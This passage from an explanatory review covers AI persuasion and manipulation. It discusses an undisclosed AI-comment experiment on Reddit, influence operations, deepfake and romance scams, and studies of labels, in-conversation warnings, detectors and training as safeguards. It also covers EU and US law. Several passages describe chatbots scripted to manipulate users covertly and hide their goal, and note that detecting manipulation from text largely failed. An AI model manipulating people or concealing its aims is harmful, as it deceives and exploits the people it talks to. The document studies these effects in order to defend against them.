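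These participants had used the chatbot for only a few minutes. Someone attached to a character might find its guilt trips much harder to ignore, or might have learned not to take them seriously. The companies could find out from their usage records.

### An undisclosed test on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted over 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Some comments were written in the voice of an invented person whose background suited the argument, such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

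The team compared three versions of the AI. One wrote generic replies. Another tailored its replies to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which an LLM guessed from their earlier posts. The third had extra training on comments that had earned deltas. According to a draft summary, the tailored comments earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users' comments. After the forum's moderators made the test public in April 2025, users and other academics condemned it, and the team decided not to publish.

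This is rare evidence of an effect on people who had not signed up for a study, but the comparison with ordinary users is weak. Nobody randomly assigned posters to human or AI replies, and a typical user may spend only a minute on a comment. Posters had also asked for counterarguments, and giving a delta takes almost no effort. The comparison between the tailored and generic versions is fairer, and the one-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. That agrees with the experiments in which tailoring added little.

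According to the researchers, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. The public learned of the test only because the team told the moderators.

### Influence campaigns and scams

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The best-documented cases come from AI companies that catch people misusing their models. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm, that had used its models to write posts and comments. It rated their reach on a six-point scale, and none scored above 2, meaning hardly any real people had engaged with them.

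In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake social media personas for several political clients. The operators used Anthropic's model Claude to write in each persona's voice and to decide when the persona should comment on, like or share posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content spread widely. Counts like these measure activity and attention, so they do not show whether the personas changed anyone's opinion.

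*Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, 2025) examined a Russian-linked website that had begun rewriting news stories with an OpenAI model. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a test with volunteers, the newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. AI seems to have made the propaganda easier to produce. The study doesn't show how the site affected its actual readers.

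Scams leave clearer evidence because the victim loses money. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which every other participant was an AI-generated imitation of a colleague, including the chief financial officer. According to the police, the imitations appeared to be recordings that gave him orders and barely interacted with him. The fraudsters used faces and voices he trusted and did not need sensors, tailoring or a headset.

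Fraudsters impersonated bosses by email long before deepfakes existed, so a successful deepfake fraud shows that AI can be used this way, but not how much it added. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) studied the role of LLMs in romance scams. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and concluded that LLMs were already widely used there. They also ran a small experiment in which volunteers texted for a week with a human and, unknowingly, with an LLM. Afterwards, 46% complied with a harmless request from the LLM and 18% with one from the human. A harmless request is much easier to grant than a transfer of savings, but this is one of the few tests of AI influence that builds up over time.

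### What users say they accept and fear

In *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, Bozkir and Kasneci (2025) surveyed 1,036 people in Germany about voice assistants in VR and mixed reality. Most were willing to use them but worried about privacy, security and trust. Each person read about one version of the assistant. Responses did not clearly differ by whether it followed simple voice commands or ran on an LLM, or by whether it processed speech on the headset or on a company's servers.

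People who used generative AI every day were more accepting, while people who had owned a headset were less accepting. When participants ranked 12 kinds of data, they were most worried about location and least worried about body temperature and the state of virtual objects.

Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues surveyed 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about AR that tracks users' eyes (*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, 2025). Participants read short scenarios in which software inferred something about a user from their gaze. They were less comfortable if other people could see the data and more comfortable if the use benefited them. Germans were more concerned than Americans.

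People also objected more to software that worked out their identity or sexual preference than to software that detected alertness or stress. This suggests that users may not guard against the loop, because a virtual salesperson would have little use for a customer's sexual preference but could use her alertness and stress from one remark to the next.

None of this measures influence. The participants judged written descriptions, and only 96 of the 1,036 people in the first survey currently used such headsets. People also can't report influence they haven't noticed, and how worried they are may not reflect how easily they can be persuaded.

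### Why effects are hard to see from outside

Real-life cases lack a control group. Suppose people who wear a certain model of smart glasses buy one brand of coffee more often than other people do. The assistant in the glasses may have steered them towards it, but they may be richer than average, or live in cities where that brand has more shops. To separate these explanations, someone would have to switch off the assistant's recommendations for a random half of the wearers.

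A company that runs augmented reality glasses could easily measure how its AI influences users by comparing versions of it on random groups. Online platforms routinely run such tests on their products but seldom publish the results. Outsiders can build and test their own chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did for their eight weeks of hidden persuasion, but this doesn't show how a company's chatbot influences its users.

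The known cases are also a skewed sample, because investigators find the operations that are clumsy or large enough to attract notice. The poor results in OpenAI's report may therefore be weak evidence about operations nobody caught. Claims by people who sell influence are biased the other way, since sellers gain by exaggerating what they can do.

A successful covert operation would leave few traces. If the man in the coffeehouse buys the car, the dealer's records will show an ordinary sale, and he will remember making up his own mind. A platform's logs might be the only evidence of the couple at the next table.

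## How well safeguards work

Outsiders can rarely prove covert influence afterward, so most proposed safeguards try to prevent it or weaken it as it happens. The easiest is to tell people what they are dealing with. The man in the coffeehouse might listen differently if he knew that the couple were AI-generated, that a carmaker was paying for them, or that his glasses were measuring his pupils. In experiments, telling people about a speaker's motives has protected them much better than telling them whether the speaker is an AI.

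### Labels and motives

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment from the last week of July 2026 in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal.

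| Disclosure | Increase in support for the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference. The analysis ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it. But at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no new information.

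A label may fail to make a message less persuasive even when it tells people that an AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

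One explanation is that people judge the speaker and the argument separately. If a speaker says that a policy would save each household £200 a year, learning that the speaker is an AI gives the listener no particular reason to doubt the figure. Disclosure of sensing may work the same way. In the biosignal experiment by Wei and colleagues, ratings of the chatbot fell after the announcement, but opinion change didn't clearly fall. However, the order of the conversations could explain the lower ratings.

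The chatbot's instructions gave people a reason for doubt because they showed that someone had told it to make a one-sided case and hide that it was doing so. People who read the instructions said they argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier. The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies.

However, half of the persuasive effect remained after the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure worked, and they expect that people might stop paying attention to the notices after seeing many of them. On the other hand, participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, whereas in real life some people would read the notice and leave. The disclosure also hurt the campaign's reputation, which gives sponsors a reason to leave it out or to mislead people about their purpose.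 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

The coffeehouse differs from these experiments because the man believes the couple are real customers. He would learn from an AI label that they aren't, and he might then infer that somebody had paid for them. If a label named the carmaker, he wouldn't need to infer this.

### Warnings during a conversation

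Labels appear at the start, but a manipulative AI can change its tactics with every reply. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested warnings attached to individual messages. 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a subject they were unsure about, and the AI secretly tried to make them agree with a negative belief. After its third reply, about half the participants began to see tags on manipulative messages. They could open a tag to see the suspect wording, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

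People without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the AI's position, and people with them moved 3.3 points, 78% less. This is the largest protective effect in any of these studies, but it depended on information that no real user would have. Before writing each reply, the AI recorded which tactic and incentive it was about to use, and the interface displayed that record rather than detecting the manipulation itself.

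The researchers had tried to detect manipulation from the text alone and given up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM's agreement with them was barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The AI was manipulative in every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether false alarms would put people off honest advice.

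*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings from a working detector. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI scripted to use tricks such as flattering them or favouring a brand. One group had no help, two got a briefing about such tricks beforehand, and two saw warnings when the detector found one. In each pair, one group also had to write a response before continuing.

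Without safeguards, people followed the AI's steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings during the conversation cut this to 53.7%, the only statistically significant reduction. When people had to write a response, the rate was 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either of the other two. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to establish that briefings are useless or that writing a response does harm.

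The warnings worked without making people better at spotting manipulation themselves. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and those who saw warnings flagged no more than the rest. People might therefore lose the protection when they use an AI without the detector. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite evidence that people get used to repeated warnings and begin to ignore them, which would be a particular problem in glasses worn all day.

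### Playing the part of a language model

Training people could give them protection that carries over from one system to another. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge et al., 2026) presents LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play an LLM going through its training. They predict the next word of a text, then imitate example answers, then choose whichever of two acceptable answers earns the higher reward. Some exercises deal with persuasion, including how an LLM can use emotional appeals and personal information.

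The study assigned 274 people in the United States to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then met one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without offering any cause, and one helped with a hotel booking while promoting "Featured" hotels.

The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.34 to 0.99). If half of the people who watched the video had been persuaded, about 37% of those who took the tutorial would have been. The interval only just excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

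The main objection is that the tutorial also made people less likely to give to the charity. A safeguard that makes people resist everything would also make them reject good advice. Fan and colleagues point to signs that people distinguished between the agents. Among people who paid anything, those who had taken the tutorial gave the charity more on average ($71.81 against $62.54) and gave the agent without a cause less ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial affected who refused. The remaining groups may have differed in other ways, so random assignment no longer ensures a fair comparison.

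People who took the tutorial also rated the hotel agent as more ethical than the other group did, even though it was steering them towards particular hotels. Knowing how an LLM works may do little to help people notice a sponsor's influence on its recommendations. The persuasion followed the tutorial in the same session, so the study does not show whether the benefit would last a week.

### Noise, local processing and logs

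Labels, warnings and training do not reduce the data a persuader has. Technical limits are meant to remove some of that data, or at least to record how the persuader uses it.

Software can make it harder to recognise a person from recordings of her movements by adding random jitter, smoothing the movements, or removing some of the frames. But jitter makes a precise player look clumsy, smoothing makes a fast player look slow, and missing frames make a player's movements look jerky.

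Ibragimov and Ragan (2026), in *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, asked 286 people to judge *Beat Saber* recordings that privacy methods had shifted by 1 to 11 centimetres. The size of the shift helped predict whether people would agree to share a recording, but their ratings of its accuracy, timing, privacy and trustworthiness were much better predictors. This is partly to be expected, because people who distrust a method will probably also refuse to use it, but it still suggests that engineers can't judge from the size of the shift alone whether people will accept a privacy method.

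Few papers have tested these methods with users. Of the 15 earlier papers that Ibragimov and Ragan compared, nine measured the distortion and only three ran a user study, with 18, 19 and 182 participants. Ibragimov and Ragan's own participants watched altered recordings instead of playing with altered movements, so their study doesn't measure how the methods would affect someone using a headset.

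These methods also address a different threat from Rosenberg's. In Ibragimov and Ragan's scenario, a trusted website receives the original recording and disguises it before strangers can download it. In Rosenberg's coffeehouse, the threat is the platform, which would have the original. Noise is also better at hiding identity than reactions. A virtual salesperson needs to know only whether the customer is looking at the car or the door, and noise strong enough to hide that would probably also stop the customer from selecting items by looking at them.

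Local processing keeps raw data on the device, as Apple does with gaze data. It doesn't restrain the device's maker, and a persuasive system running on the device could use data about the wearer's pupils without sending it anywhere. Local processing could also help protect the wearer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely downloadable model for their detector partly so that the detector might one day run on a user's own machine, without sending her conversations to another company.

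Wei and colleagues call for a "genuinely non-sensed mode", in which the persuader receives no bodily signals. Users who turned sensing off would need some proof that the signals had stopped, because they couldn't tell for themselves. Even a working mode couldn't turn off head tracking, which the headset needs to draw the scene.

For each sponsored conversation, an audit log could record who paid, what instructions the AI had, which sensor readings it received and what it said next. An inspector could then check whether the AI salesperson changed the subject when the customer's pupils changed size. Logs wouldn't protect the customer during the conversation, and they would preserve the kind of intimate record that Rosenberg wants platforms to delete. He argues that AR platforms need to monitor users' behaviour from moment to moment but don't need to store it. Keeping logs only for sponsored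 conversations, and only for a fixed period, would reduce the conflict between auditing and privacy but not remove it.

### Shorter and slower replies

A regulator could also restrict the AI's output. In the policy experiments, limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, though it remained as persuasive as the coached debaters.

A limit on all chatbots would hurt a student who wants a full explanation or a patient who wants to know every side effect of a drug. Slowing replies to human typing speed would make spoken conversation in a headset almost unusable, since people were already bothered by delays there after four seconds. Limiting only sponsored and political messages would do much less harm, but it would also do little in the showroom, where speech already slows the AI down.

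### Tests by developers

AI companies can test their models for manipulation before release, but they disagree about whether manipulation is among the most serious risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind the manipulation results the company published for Gemini 3 Pro.

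OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in 2025 and relies on usage rules and investigations instead. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion, on the grounds that nobody yet understood the capability well enough. Both companies have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks signatories agree to assess.

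Such tests examine a model in a chat window, but a sponsor may later give it a face, a customer's history and a stream of sensor data. A model could therefore pass and still become much more persuasive in someone else's product. The thresholds are also set for large-scale harm. Selling one person a car they don't need would fall far below them, even if the same system did it to a great many people one at a time.

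### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. Using such a technique breaks the law only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

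The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets these conditions. The harm may be financial, physical or psychological, and its significance depends on factors such as severity, duration and how vulnerable the affected people are. A company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone. The Commission says virtual reality could make subliminal manipulation more sophisticated. But it considers an appeal to emotion lawful if the system is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information, and it accepts a music service that detects listeners' moods to choose songs.

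A companion rule bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

The AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people affected. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that people must be told no later than their first exposure to the system, but that the Act doesn't require an explanation of why the system is there. Data-protection law may require one.

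Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the kinds of disclosure with the weakest experimental support. Providers must make sure users know that a chatbot is an AI, but telling users this made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Article 50 doesn't require providers to disclose the chatbot's purpose, even though doing so halved its persuasive effect in the experiment.

An amendment changed some of the Act's deadlines shortly before they fell due. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates for marking AI output come from Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the new date for high-risk systems comes from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

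| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people about chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for high-risk systems such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

### American consumer law

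The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5, but its general consumer law covers many of the same tricks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long considered disguised advertisements deceptive. A rule it adopted in 2024 also bans testimonials from customers who don't exist.

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose any "synthetic performer", with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that the term covers a computer-generated figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real person. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*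 (2026) notes that the duty applies in any medium, whether or not the advertisement is misleading.

### Would the law catch the couple in the coffeehouse?

Suppose the couple appear without a label, praise a car they have never owned, and change the subject in response to the man's facial expressions and pupil size. He then buys an ordinary car at a normal price.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
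|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Probably not | The technique is deceptive, but buying an ordinary car is hardly significant harm |
| EU duty to label deepfakes | Probably | The Commission counts realistic people who could plausibly exist |
| EU duty to announce emotion recognition | Probably | The system infers feelings or intentions from his body |
| EU consumer law | Yes | It bans sellers from posing as consumers |
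| US federal consumer law | Probably | The testimonial comes from customers who don't exist |
| New York's advertising law | Probably, in New York | The couple look human and are computer-generated |

The answer on Article 5 would change if the couple talked the man into a ruinous loan. EU consumer law doesn't depend on the size of the loss, because it requires only that a practice be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The duty to announce emotion recognition also has a gap, because a carmaker could argue that its system measures only where the man is looking, and that attention is neither an emotion nor an intention.

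Most of these rules apply to disguising the advertisement. A carmaker could comply by labelling the couple as an advertisement and telling the man, perhaps when he first set up his glasses, that they would read his emotions. The couple could then keep adjusting their conversation in response to his pupils. From December 2027, the high-risk rules would add duties such as risk management and human oversight, but they would not ban this adjustment.

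Enforcement would be difficult even against the unlabelled version. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the authorities, but the man has no such grounds because he thinks he overheard two strangers.

### Banning the loop

Rosenberg proposes rules for AI persuasion in virtual and augmented reality. Virtual products in advertisements would have to look different from real ones, for example by glowing or shimmering. Virtual salespeople would have to look different from human staff, disclose when they are promoting something, and name the sponsor. He would ban avatars that borrow a user's facial features. His most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which an AI works to increase its persuasive effect on a user.

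The experiment on motives reasonably supports naming the sponsor. The ban is harder to justify as Rosenberg words it, because his four steps also describe good teaching. A tutor explains fractions, sees that the pupil looks puzzled, tries a diagram and checks her face again. A program that treats fear of flying might slow a simulated take-off when the patient's pulse rises. Both try to change what a person believes or does. A text chatbot that answers an objection also reacts to the user and adjusts, so a literal ban could cover most useful conversations. Rosenberg recognises part of this difficulty, since he accepts that an AI tutor or assistant could build rapport by mirroring a user's speech and gestures.

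The law could instead look at who chose the goal. The pupil wants to understand fractions, whereas the man in the coffeehouse never asked anyone to sell him a car. But many services have mixed goals. A tutoring company also wants parents to renew their subscription, and a customer who asks a virtual salesperson for help wants good advice, while the system's sponsor wants a sale. The Commission's examples of illegal exploitation include a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

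A narrower ban would forbid an AI from using biosignals to promote a choice that benefits its operator or a sponsor. An AI tutor could still respond to a student's puzzled face while teaching fractions, but not while selling the next course. Regulators would need logs to check compliance, and companies would dispute whether a given exchange was teaching or selling.

Such a ban wouldn't affect persuasion through words alone, for which the evidence is much stronger. The evidence that biosignals make persuasion more effective comes from one small, inconclusive study. The main argument for acting now is that a ban would disrupt little existing business, since nobody has yet documented a company that uses biosignals to sell.
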